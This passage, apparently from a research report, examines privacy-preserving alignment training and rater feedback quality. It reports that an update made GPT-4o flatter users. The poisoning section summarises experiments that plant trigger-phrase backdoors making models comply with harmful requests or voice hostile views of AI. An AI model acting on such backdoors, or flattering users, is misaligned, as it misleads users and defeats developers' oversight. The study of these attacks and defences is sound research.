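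Private training is less likely to remove refusals that a model learned beforehand, because the penalty for drift discourages the model from unlearning them. An example from Cho and Sun shows the benefit and limits of relying on these earlier refusals. They asked a public model, which they had not aligned themselves, for the phone number of a company's chief executive, and had the private reward model choose among several of its answers. The reward model chose an invented phone number when given two or four answers, and a refusal when given eight or more. It can only choose a refusal if the public model has written one. The example also covers a single prompt and has no non-private reward model for comparison.

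Yang and colleagues measured privacy, helpfulness and harmlessness separately, though their method of adding synthetic privacy examples has no $\varepsilon$. In a model with 270 million parameters, accuracy on harmlessness fell steadily from 46.1% to 42.7% as they added more of these examples, while helpfulness stayed between 58% and 59%. In a model with 2 billion parameters, harmlessness did not fall steadily and was highest, at 48.9%, with the most privacy examples. This is weak evidence that privacy conflicts with harmlessness, because the fall in the small model amounts to about five of the 150 test questions. Every harmlessness score was also below 50%, so the models favoured the worse answer more often than not even without privacy examples. The experiment provides little evidence of how the noise in differential privacy affects refusals, but it was right to measure each goal separately.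 A private model needs separate scores for helpfulness, for refusing harmful requests and for wrongly refusing harmless ones.

### Does noise hide minority preferences first?

Differential privacy must reduce alignment quality to some extent, because a guarantee that limits one person's influence also limits the influence of a small group. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ per person, five people together can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.6, setting $\delta$ aside. A view that only five raters hold can therefore barely affect the model, whatever method the developer uses. For 500 people the limit is $e^{50}$, which is too large to matter in practice.

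Randomised response is much less accurate for small groups. Suppose a developer uses it at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ to estimate what share of a religious group prefers one answer, with one label from each member. With 2,000 members, the typical error is about 5 percentage points. With 20 members, it is 46 points, which makes the estimate useless. Without privacy, the error for 20 members would be 11 points, which is poor but might still be small enough to detect a strong preference.

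Once corrected, this kind of noise doesn't favour the majority on average, and more data reduces the error. Two other techniques introduce a bias towards the majority that more data doesn't reduce. One is the clipping in DP-SGD, which tends to weaken unusual opinions most.

The other is relabelling, as in Teku's method. After training on half the data, the first model judges the other half, and the method combines its verdict with the noisy label. It estimates the model's error rate from how often the two disagree. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the device reverses 38% of labels, so if the model disagrees with 45% of the reports, its estimated error rate is

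$$\frac{0.45-0.38}{1-2\times 0.38}\approx 0.3.$$

When the model and the report disagree, the method uses whichever has the lower error rate over the whole dataset. With only two sources, it either keeps all the noisy labels or replaces all of them with the model's choices. If raters split 80 to 20 on a question and the model has learned to predict the majority's answer, replacement turns the split into 100 to 0 in the second half of the data. Average quality may well improve because most people get what they prefer, but the replaced labels no longer include the preferences of the other 20%.

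Evidence from other tasks supports the concern about DP-SGD. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found that private training reduced accuracy most for groups and classes with few examples. A model that classified faces by gender was already less accurate on Black faces than on white ones, and private training widened the gap. They found similar effects in other image tasks and in sentiment analysis. Those tasks have correct answers, so the harm shows up as errors. In preference data, losing a minority view may look like an improvement, because a model that always sides with the majority can score well on a test set of mostly majority choices.

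The alignment experiments in the table average over all raters, so they can't show whether this happens. Cho and Sun leave the study of preferences that differ between groups to future work. A researcher could test this directly by training reward models on PRISM with and without differential privacy, then using its participant profiles to compare the models' accuracy for each group.

A developer could not close such a gap simply by giving the smaller group's labels more weight. Under randomised response, the extra weight multiplies the noise in those labels as much as the signal. Under DP-SGD, counting someone's record ten times lets that person move the model ten times as far, so the developer must add ten times the noise to keep the same guarantee. Recruiting more people from the group would help under either method, but the developer would have to collect sensitive facts about more of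 them to know whom to recruit.

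## Can a model be aligned without holding the raw data?

Differential privacy usually leaves the original records with the developer, but developers can also hold less raw data. They can strip out personal details, train on invented records, leave the data on people's devices, keep it inside hardware that restricts access, or collect less of it. Most of these methods change who can see the data but don't make it harmless.

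### Redaction

OpenAI runs ChatGPT conversations through its Privacy Filter before contractors read them. In April 2026 it released a version that anyone can download, with a model card explaining the design (OpenAI, 2026). The filter is a small language model that labels text instead of writing it. It marks each token (a word or part of a word) as ordinary text or as part of a name, postal address, email address, phone number, web address, date, account number, or secret such as a password. The label also shows whether the token begins, continues or ends the detail. A final step picks the most probable valid sequence of labels, so that a phone number can't end before it has begun. The developer can then replace each detail with a placeholder.

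| OpenAI's test | Share of personal details found | Share of flagged text that was personal |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark of invented text in six languages | 98% | 94% |
| Invented medical and legal questions | 80% | 41% |
| Short examples with a clue before the detail ("my home number is...") | 86% | 95% |
| The same kind of detail with no clue | 58% | 82% |

Suppose each conversation contains five personal details and the filter misses them independently. If it catches 98% of details, about 10% of conversations will still contain at least one after filtering. If it catches 80%, about two-thirds will. The medical and legal result is partly due to odd labelling in that dataset, and the filter scored about 96% on both measures after extra training on a tenth of the dataset's training examples. OpenAI uses a specially trained version internally, so its contractors may see fewer personal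 details than the public figures suggest.

OpenAI says the filter can miss uncommon names, regional naming conventions, initials and ambiguous references, so people with unusual names may get less protection. The filter is also less reliable when the clue that identifies private data is far from the data itself, as when a user says early on that "marigold" will stand for her electricity account number and gives the number much later. OpenAI suggests that the training data had too few such examples. The filter's design is also a limit, because each of its eight layers can pass information across at most 128 tokens in either direction, so a clue more than about 1,000 tokens away can't help.

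A larger problem is that none of the eight categories covers illness, pregnancy, work or family. OpenAI designed the filter to keep context that isn't strongly tied to a person, and says in its announcement that the filter is "not an anonymization tool". Suppose the woman who asked about sertraline lives in a city of a million people, about 7,000 of whom are women aged 34. If 5% of those women are pregnant and 4% of the pregnant women take sertraline, only about 14 women fit her message. If she also mentions an employer with 1% of the city's workers, she is probably the only one left.

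A stricter filter could change "34" to "in her thirties" and delete the mention of her pregnancy, but the rater would then be judging answers to a different question. Redaction works best on details that don't affect the answer, such as names and account numbers. It would also protect users more if it happened earlier. Privacy Filter can run on a laptop or in a web browser, so a chatbot could make the redacted copy on the user's own device and keep only that copy for training.

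### Synthetic preference records

A developer can also learn what raters prefer and then apply those preferences to prompts that are already public. Gao and Yang call their version of this DPPrefSyn, in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*. It has four steps:

1. A public model turns each private prompt, together with one of its answers, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting the rejected answer's list from the chosen answer's gives a direction, which shows what the rater liked more.
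2. The method shortens these lists to 20 numbers and sorts the records into five groups with similar preferences, adding noise for differential privacy both times.
3. It trains a simple reward model for each group with DP-SGD.
4. An open model writes five answers to each public prompt. The method draws one of the groups at random, with larger groups more likely, and uses that group's reward model to find the best and worst answers. Those two become a new preference record, unless their scores are too close.

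The synthetic records contain no private text. The developer needs the real records to generate them, but could then delete the real ones and train any number of models on the synthetic ones without using more of the privacy budget.

Gao and Yang tested this on three datasets by training Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of cases at $\varepsilon = 2$ in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the one that human raters had chosen.

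| Private records | Source of public prompts | Before training | Real records, with privacy | Real records, no privacy | DPPrefSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant conversations (14,167) | Alpaca instructions | 2.1% | 6.2% | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Anthropic's public preference data (160,800) | SafeRLHF questions | 12.1% | 37.0% | 38.7% | 56.5% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts (92,858) | BBC news articles | 11.6% | 62.0% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

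Surprisingly, synthetic records made under a privacy limit beat real ones used without any limit. This is probably mostly because a capable chat model wrote the synthetic answers, which gave Pythia better examples to imitate. When Gao and Yang used answers from the same chat model in private training on OpenAssistant, the score rose from 6.1% to 9.5%, against 11.9% for DPPrefSyn. Better answers therefore account for more than half of the gap between the two methods. The results also depend heavily on which model writes the answers. With Llama 3 writing them, DPPrefSyn did worse than private training on the real records for two of the three newer models that Gao and Yang tried.

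These comparisons don't show how much the raters' preferences contributed. On Anthropic's data, Pythia scored 55.2% after learning to imitate the preferred synthetic answers, and DPO on the pairs added only 1.3 points. To measure the effect of the preferences, a developer could have the same chat model write the answers, then pick the preferred one in each pair at random. If training on these random picks worked nearly as well, the developer could skip the private data.

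The method also has drawbacks that an average win rate doesn't show. It discards any group with less than a ninth of the records, so the preferences of a distinctive 10% of raters could disappear. It can teach the model about sertraline in pregnancy only if the public prompts include something similar. The privacy guarantee covers one record, not everything a rater contributed. The published algorithm also draws groups according to their exact sizes in the private data, but the privacy proof includes no budget for this. Adding noise to the five counts would fix the problem and use little privacy budget.

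### Training on people's own devices

In federated training, the records stay where they are and the model travels. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *FedRLHF*, adapted this to human feedback. A server sends the current model $\theta_t$ to each of $K$ participants, which may be people's devices or whole organisations. Each participant trains its copy on its own feedback and sends back only the change in the parameters, $\Delta_k$. The server averages the changes and starts again:

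$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k .$$

One experiment used the film ratings of ten people. Over five rounds, the shared model's accuracy at predicting whether someone would rate a film highly rose from 63% to 78%, but the correlation between predicted and actual preferences ranged from 0.06 for one person to 0.61 for another. In the other experiment, five simulated review sites trained GPT-2 to write reviews with a given sentiment. The result matched or slightly beat training on pooled data, though this comparison used a single run. A program simulated the feedback in both experiments, so they show that the procedure can work on small models but provide little evidence about how it would work with real raters.

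A leading chatbot is far too large to train on a phone, and its developer would not want to send out the parameters, so researchers look for smaller pieces to train. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) describes an earlier method, FedBiscuit, in which each device trains only a small model that picks the better of two answers, while the main model stays fixed. It also notes that in any such scheme, each device sees only a fragment of human preferences. For example, one user's feedback may be all about helpfulness and another's all about harm. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (2026) handles differences between participants by giving each one a small private add-on to the shared model. The add-on never leaves the device, but updates to the shared model do, and the method doesn't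 yet include differential privacy.

### What the updates give away

Those updates can contain the text they came from. Inside a language model, a layer multiplies a matrix $Z$, which has one row for each token of the message, by a matrix of parameters $W$ to get $Q = ZW$. The gradient that training computes for $W$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = Z^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Q},$$

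so each of its columns is a weighted sum of the rows of $Z$. A message of 16 tokens can fill at most 16 of the layer's thousands of dimensions. An attacker who has the model can test which words fit into that small space. In chatbots, the representation of each word depends only on the words before it, so the attacker can recover the message one word at a time.

*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) used this on a four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. From the gradient of a single 16-token text, the attack recovered about 99% of the words, and from a batch of eight texts about 92%. With a little noise, it still recovered 91% of a 128-token text, which is long enough for the whole message about sertraline. More noise gave better protection, especially with larger batches. At the highest level tested, the attack recovered 71% of a single text but only 19% of a batch of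 eight. The model's accuracy hardly fell until the noise was over ten times stronger than that, so a developer could probably add more.

These attacks targeted ordinary text prediction, not preference training. DPO's gradients pass through the same layers and have the same structure, so similar attacks seem likely to work on it. Text should be harder to recover from an update that sums many training steps, as in FedRLHF, than from one gradient. But sending only a small add-on is not a reliable defence. *MineGrad* (2026) recovered practically every word of a news item from the updates to very small add-ons, by combining a few words recovered from each layer.

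### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of the devices' updates, which is all it needs. Each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three devices have updates of 5, 2 and 4. After adding and subtracting the secret numbers, they might send 23, −21 and 9. The server can't recover any one device's update, but the messages still add up to 11. Real systems do this for every parameter, with arithmetic that makes each message look completely random.

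The sum can still leak private information. *Lotto* (2024) notes that an attacker can use a summed update to test whether someone's text was in the training data, and *SOMP* (2026) reconstructs text from updates that combine several messages. A dishonest server may also pretend that a device has dropped out, which lets it recover that device's secret numbers and uncover its update. According to the survey *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), the guarantee covers only a single round of training. If a hundred people took part in one round and all but one of them took part in the next, the difference between the two sums would roughly equal the missing person's update.

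Secure aggregation works best with differential privacy. Each device adds a little noise, and the combined noise in the sum is enough to hide any one person's contribution. *DisAgg* (2026) describes this combination as a strong, provable guarantee. The total noise can be much smaller than in local differential privacy, where each device must add enough noise to hide its own update.

### Protected hardware

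Google now trains some models with a different method, in which the data leaves the phone but Google's staff can't read it. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that shields a computation from the rest of the machine and from whoever runs it. Before a phone uploads anything, it checks a public log that lists every program allowed to process the data. It then encrypts the data, and a key service running in protected hardware gives the decryption key only to those programs. Outsiders can read the programs and check that they add the promised noise.

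Google uses the system for its Android keyboard. For a Japanese model, it collected data from 17.8 million devices in about six days, while the older federated system used 8.5 million over 38 days. Having all the data at the start also lets the program spread each device's contributions evenly, which reduces the noise it needs. An English model trained this way matched the existing one on typing speed and corrections, in three weeks instead of two months. Daly and colleagues report a privacy budget three times smaller, but on a different scale from $\varepsilon$. By the standard conversion, with $\delta = 10^{-8}$, $\varepsilon$ fell from about 7.5 to 4.2 for everything on one device. That is a real improvement, but the limit is still loose for a secret an attacker can easily guess.

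These keyboard models have at most 10 million parameters, so a chatbot with 8 billion is at least 800 times larger. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the protection adds less than 7% overhead when running a model of that size and almost none for a larger one. Training is harder, because it would need protected graphics processors and faster links between machines. Users also have to trust the chip makers, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware has known weaknesses.

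Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing already use protected hardware, or something similar, to run AI models for requests that are too demanding for a phone. None of these systems does alignment training, and neither does Google's keyboard system. One practical reason, besides size, is that contractors can't compare the answers if nobody can read the conversations, so the feedback has to come from the users themselves or from another model inside the hardware.

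Google has taken a step in that direction with Recorder, its speech transcription app. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how a language model inside protected hardware sorts transcripts by topic, and the system releases only noisy totals, with $\varepsilon = 1$ for each user. The same system can use a model to grade the app's summaries, so developers would learn how often the summaries fail without seeing individual recordings.

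### Studying conversations in bulk

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool Anthropic has for learning from users' conversations without having people read them. AI models analyse the conversations and report general patterns. The safeguards include a minimum size for any group reported and automated checks for private details. These make disclosure less likely but, unlike Recorder's noise, don't set a mathematical limit on it, and Anthropic still holds the conversations.

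Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026. In a pilot that year, three outside institutions ran their own studies with it. Anthropic drew about 250,000 Claude conversations each for Stanford and Oxford, and about 250,000 coding sessions for METR, which evaluates AI systems. The conversations came from consumer accounts, not business customers. The partners first tested their questions on a public set of chats, and Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions.

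Clio is used to study how people use models rather than to train models, but it could still reduce the need for private training data. If it showed that many users ask about medicines in pregnancy, a developer could pay doctors and patients to write realistic questions on the subject and have raters judge the model's answers. No users' messages would enter the training set. The invented questions might be calmer and clearer than real ones, but the developer could compare the two sets in aggregate and ask the writers for changes.

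### Feedback from an AI judge

A developer can also replace most of the raters with a model. In the best-known version, *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote a short list of principles, such as choosing the less harmful answer. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers using a principle from the list, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten versions. A model then compared pairs of new answers using the principles, and its choices became the labels for harmlessness, while people still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

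AI labels can work about as well as human ones. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues trained one model to summarise text using AI feedback and another using human feedback. People preferred the first model's summaries to those of a model with no preference training 71% of the time, and the second model's 73% of the time.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge removes the privacy risk to raters, since a model has no religion or employer to expose, but users are still at risk. If the judge works on real chats, no contractor reads a user's message about sertraline, but the chatbot may still train on it and memorise it. Only public or invented prompts avoid that. The judge was also trained on data from people, so that older model may contain some of the private data.

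An AI judge's mistakes are also harder to average out. If 100 raters each have an independent 20% chance of choosing the worse answer, the majority will almost certainly be right, but a model that misjudges a certain kind of question can give 100 wrong labels. In 2023, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 reached the same verdict only 65% of the time when they swapped the order of two answers. Newer judges are much more capable, but their reliability still depends on the task. When OpenAI tested Privacy Filter, it had GPT-5.4 check the benchmark for errors. People agreed with all 100 verdicts they reviewed on details that the benchmark had left unmarked. On details that it had perhaps marked wrongly, they agreed with only 85%, and OpenAI didn't use those verdicts.

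Developers can measure such errors by having people check a sample of the labels. This is harder for questions about values, where the principles leave more open to interpretation. For example, a principle that favors fair answers about religion doesn't define fairness, so the judge will apply one view of it to everyone. PRISM's participants disagreed about such things, and developers can't learn how people disagree without asking them.

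### Small panels of informed volunteers

The remaining option is to ask fewer people. In the experiment by Sana, Wu and Wells, a representative panel of 145 raters produced better models than the whole PRISM pool. A developer could recruit such a panel, explain exactly who will see the answers, pay its members, and let them withdraw. Members could discuss invented cases instead of their own lives, which would also protect their friends and relatives.

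A panel of 145 people could rank answers to 33,000 prompts, as many as Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT's reward model. Each person would handle about 228 prompts, which would take 19 hours at five minutes per prompt. At $30 an hour, wages for the whole panel would be about $83,000. Recruitment and training would add to this, but the total could still be well below the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a small data contract.

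A smaller panel gives the developer less coverage. If 145 people split evenly on a question, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a panel of 1,500. A random draw of 145 people would miss a group that makes up 1% of the population about 23% of the time. A lottery can reserve places for particular groups, but one or two people can't show how much a group's members disagree with each other.

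Members of a small panel are also easier to identify. Someone who knows a member's age, religion and region might pick her out of 145 people. Differential privacy would help less than usual, because hiding one person among 145 takes far more noise, relative to the signal, than hiding one among 100,000. Protecting members would depend mainly on getting their consent, storing their names separately, and deleting their data promptly. These protections are easier to provide for 145 people who know what they agreed to than for millions of users who don't.

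## Can training withstand false or hostile feedback?

A rater who knows exactly who will read her answers and trusts the people who store them can still give the developer bad data. She may disagree with most other people. She may click without reading, or work under someone else's name. She may sincerely prefer an answer that is bad for her. Or she may lie to change the model, which is called poisoning. All four cases produce the same record, that someone preferred A to B, but they need different remedies.

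### Disagreement and carelessness

In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) had annotators re-examine part of Anthropic's public preference data to find out why some labels are unreliable. Unlike the original raters, these annotators could mark both answers as bad. The table gives the causes separately for records on which the annotators often disagreed and records where they agreed that both answers were bad.

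| Cause | Annotators disagreed | Both answers bad |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mistake by the original rater | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question or too little context | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria, such as a quick answer or a careful follow-up question | 29% | 25% |
| Same criteria but different thresholds | 37% | 0% |
| Harmful advice in both answers | 0% | 39% |
| False or irrelevant content in both answers | 4% | 36% |

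In one of the clear mistakes, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked what else the chatbot would recommend. The original rater chose an answer that kept discussing board games over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together. Such mistakes were rare. About 94% of the disputed records reflected differences in taste, criteria or thresholds, so a developer who deleted every disputed label as an error would mostly be deleting opinions. A "both are bad" button would resolve many of the cases in the right-hand column, because raters would no longer have to pick a winner between two harmful answers.

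The 2% probably understates carelessness, since someone who clicks at random still picks the better answer half the time. Carelessness is easier to detect when the same person answers twice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked at PRISM participants who had scored nearly identical exchanges more than once. In a fifth of these pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. In another dataset, PluriHarms, a rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and zero to a reworded version. Raters who passed attention checks were also inconsistent, so carelessness can't be the only cause. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no opinion until asked, and then make one up.

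Raters may not remember what they chose. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people picked the better of two answers and then explained their choice. On some trials, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They missed 91% of these swaps, and many defended the rejected answer with reasons drawn from its text.

A modest number of random errors barely lowers a reward model's accuracy, which fell by only 0.9 percentage points when Wu flipped 10% of the labels. But accuracy doesn't show all the damage. The gap between the scores of good and bad answers had halved by the time 16% of labels were false for a small reward model, or 33% for a larger one. The harm also depends on which labels are false. With 30% flipped, errors on the closest calls nearly destroyed what the model had learned, while errors on the clearest cases left it largely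 intact. Honest raters presumably make most of their mistakes on close calls, so tests with random flips may understate the harm from real mistakes.

### When users sincerely reward the wrong thing

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks that this and other changes, including ones to memory, combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Even honest ratings can encourage flattery, because users can sincerely prefer a reply that agrees with them.

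Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal makes up 75% of the reward and scores an honest reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, while thumbs ratings make up the other 25% and score the flattering reply 0.6 points higher. The honest reply then leads by $0.75\times0.3-0.25\times0.6=0.075$. Its lead shrinks to 0.03 if the developer only raises the weight on thumbs ratings to 30%, or to 0.025 if instead better use of memory makes flattery more personal and raises its lead in the ratings to 0.8. With both changes, the flattering reply leads by 0.03, even though a developer who tested each change separately would have approved both.

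More ratings would not have helped, because the average would still have favored the wrong reply. Filtering out unusual raters would not have helped either if most users liked being flattered. OpenAI's own tests had a similar weakness. The small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good but did not measure sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

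OpenAI has since promised to let problems of this kind block a release even when users' ratings are good. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users tire of. It would help less if a chatbot encouraged someone to stop taking a medicine and she stayed grateful because she never connected the advice with her later illness. Some users also want answers that harm other people. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user praises the model for giving in to an attempt to get round its safety rules. In cases like these, the developer needs a standard other than the user's approval, and someone has to choose it.

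### What poisoning experiments have found

In many experiments, researchers plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular phrase or subject. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, tried to make 22 open models mention a chosen brand or political subject in this way. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tried to make models comply with harmful requests. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an attempt to make two models express hostile views of AI without being asked.

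In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied a weaker attacker, a user who can write prompts and rate the replies but can't edit the training data. They simulated the user's ratings and mixed them with ordinary feedback. Most of their tests used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single replies instead of comparisons between pairs of replies.

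| Experiment | Preference data corrupted | Model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 3% | 22 open models, trained with DPO | Mentions of the chosen subject rose by between 1 and 82 percentage points on average |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 2% | Qwen3, 1.7B, trained with DPO | Complied with practically all harmful requests that contained the phrase |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 5% | The same model, trained with PPO | Almost none |
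| *BenchDoor Attacks* | 10% | Two open models, trained with DPO | Hostile views of AI became more common, while the benchmark score still improved |
| Hillel and colleagues | 10% of 2,000 ratings | Zephyr, 7B, trained with KTO | Choice of a false claim in a multiple-choice test rose from 5% to as much as 65% |

Larger models were not reliably safer. In Fu's experiment, the attack raised mentions by 67 points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and by 12 points in the 13-billion one, but in the Qwen 2.5 family it raised them by 31 points at 7 billion parameters and 78 at 14 billion. Ordinary testing would probably have missed the change, because most of the models behaved almost normally when the phrase was absent.

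PPO is also less resistant than it appears in the table. Sanderson and colleagues corrupted 2% of the examples used to teach the model to refuse during the fine-tuning before preference training. PPO on clean preference data then seemed to remove the backdoor, and corrupting only the preference data had little effect, but the backdoor worked when they corrupted both stages. DPO was even more vulnerable, and the backdoor worked when they corrupted 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs. A developer who buys data for the two stages from different suppliers and tests each batch separately could therefore approve both and still train a compromised model.

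In Hillel and colleagues' experiments, the model often chose the false claims in multiple-choice tests but rarely repeated them in open answers. To get an invented fact into even 16% of open answers, they had to corrupt half of 10,000 ratings. Bad habits were easier to teach than false facts. With 10% of the ratings corrupted, the model wrote insecure code in 60% of open coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues describe the results under DPO as comparable, but the DPO figures they report are much lower, at 11% in the multiple-choice test and 5% in open answers.

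Hillel and colleagues' most worrying conclusion is that the number of corrupted ratings matters more than their share. In their test with fake financial news, 100 corrupted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any. Fu and colleagues found that the effect grew with the logarithm of the share, but this doesn't contradict Hillel, because the number and the share rise together when the dataset's size is fixed. If the number is what matters, a company with millions of ratings is not much safer than one with thousands. Nobody has shown this at that scale, and Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards outsiders can't test.

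An attacker who can choose which records to corrupt can do more damage than random errors. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024), corrupting 5% of the records affected one model about four times as much when the researchers chose the records deliberately as when they picked them at random. At 0.5%, deliberate selection made no consistent difference.

### Checking the raters

The oldest defence is to have several people label each record and take the majority vote. This removes most independent mistakes but costs several times as much. It also works against a small number of hostile raters. If 10% of raters are hostile and the platform randomly assigns five raters to each record, hostile raters will be the majority on fewer than 1% of records. But if raters can choose their tasks, one person with three accounts can outvote two honest raters on any record that person cares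 about. Voting also fails when raters share a mistake, such as preferring flattery. When raters honestly disagree, the developer learns more from all five labels than from the majority vote.

Hidden test questions, whose answers the developer already knows, catch raters who don't read. Suppose a rater must get 16 out of 20 two-choice questions right. Someone clicking at random has a 0.6% chance of passing, while a careful rater who is right 90% of the time fails 4% of the time. But a rater who does well on the test questions may still be dishonest on others. A poisoner can answer carefully on every subject except one and pass with a better score than many honest raters. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend adding repeated and reworded questions, which would expose raters who make up their answers but not those who lie consistently.

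Capping the number of records from each person makes poisoning harder. If 100 corrupted ratings are enough to spread a false headline, an attacker needs 20 accounts under a cap of five ratings per person, but only one if there is no cap. If Hillel is right about dilution, the cap should be a fixed number, not a percentage that lets each person contribute more as the dataset grows. Capping each person's ratings on any one subject would also help, because an attacker concentrates on a few subjects while most users do not. Both caps depend on preventing one person from posing as many, and the trade in rater accounts shows that some people can do this.

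### A filter that removes the wrong people

Developers can also drop raters whose choices look unusual. This assumes that unusual raters are wrong, and it can change the data a great deal. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. They may have judged better, but part of the difference could come from the scale, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

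Suppose 1,000 people each compare 20 pairs of answers to parents whose baby was born deaf. Most raters prefer answers that focus on cochlear implants, and each of them agrees with the majority on about 75% of the pairs. Forty raters are deaf. They often prefer answers that also recommend learning sign language, and they agree with the majority on only 30% of the pairs. Another 20 accounts belong to a man who sells a supplement that supposedly restores hearing. He picks whichever answer leaves open the possibility that his product could help, and his accounts also agree with the majority on 30% of the pairs.

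The developer drops everyone who agrees with the majority on fewer than ten pairs. On average, this removes 19 of the seller's 20 accounts, 38 of the 40 deaf raters and about four other people. Most of those removed are honest people with direct experience of the subject, so the developer loses almost all its data on what deaf people think of the answers. Average agreement with the majority in the pooled data rises only from 72% to 75%.

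The agreement rate can't separate the two groups, but other information could:

| Evidence | Deaf raters | The seller's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Which answers they prefer | Those that include sign language | Those that leave room for the supplement |
| The same pairs, reworded and in a different order | Mostly the same choices | Possibly the same choices too |
| Devices, payment details and sign-up dates | Mostly unrelated | Often shared or close together |
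| New deaf raters recruited through another channel | Make similar choices | Don't share the seller's preferences |

The last test is the hardest to cheat, because the seller doesn't control who joins the new group. If 30 deaf people recruited through schools and associations also favour the answers with sign language, the preference is real, whether or not the original accounts were genuine. Written reasons are weaker evidence, because a chatbot can write them for the seller, and Wu's experiment shows that honest people can give sincere reasons for choices they never made. Until the developer has better evidence, it can set the 61 raters' labels aside for review instead of deleting them.

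### Losses that tolerate false labels

A developer can instead keep every rater and make the training less sensitive to false labels. The correction for noise added on purpose needs the exact flip rate, which nobody knows for mistakes and lies. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, devised a version of DPO that estimates it. Let $q$ be the probability that the model currently gives to the reported label. The strength with which a record pulls the model towards that label is proportional to

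$$1-q \;\text{ in ordinary DPO},\qquad q^2(1-q)^2 \;\text{ in the new method, at its default setting.}$$

Ordinary DPO therefore learns most from the labels to which the model gives the lowest probability. If someone falsely marks a refusal as the better response in an obvious case, and the model gives that label a probability of 5%, the label has a weight of 0.95 in training. That is nearly twice the weight of a label with a probability of 50%, which is 0.5. In the new method, the false label has a weight of about 0.002, compared with 0.06 for the 50% label.

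After training, the method estimates how many labels are false and flags the least likely ones. Fujisawa and colleagues tested it by flipping up to 40% of the labels. On a cleaned-up version of Anthropic's data, it estimated the flipped share almost perfectly. On film reviews, its estimates were accurate up to 20% and then levelled off, reaching about 24% when 40% of labels were flipped.

The method assumes that a model which has learned the truth would give false labels a very low probability. That holds for whether a film review is positive, but not for questions on which people differ. Suppose that raters split 80 to 20. Under ordinary DPO, the model settles at predicting the majority's choice 80% of the time. In the new formula, $q$ and $1-q$ are interchangeable, so a label for either answer always has an equally strong effect on the model, and the majority's labels outweigh the minority's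 at every step. Unless something else restrains it, the model moves towards predicting the majority's choice 100% of the time, as if all raters agreed.

This makes it hard to interpret the method's estimate that about 25% of the labels in Anthropic's original data are false. Yeh and colleagues found few plain mistakes even among the disputed records in that data. Some of the flagged labels seem worthless, because Fujisawa and colleagues often found harmful information in both answers. Models trained without the flagged records also won more comparisons. But GPT-4 judged those comparisons, and a judge with mainstream tastes would also favor these models if the removed records had expressed minority opinions.

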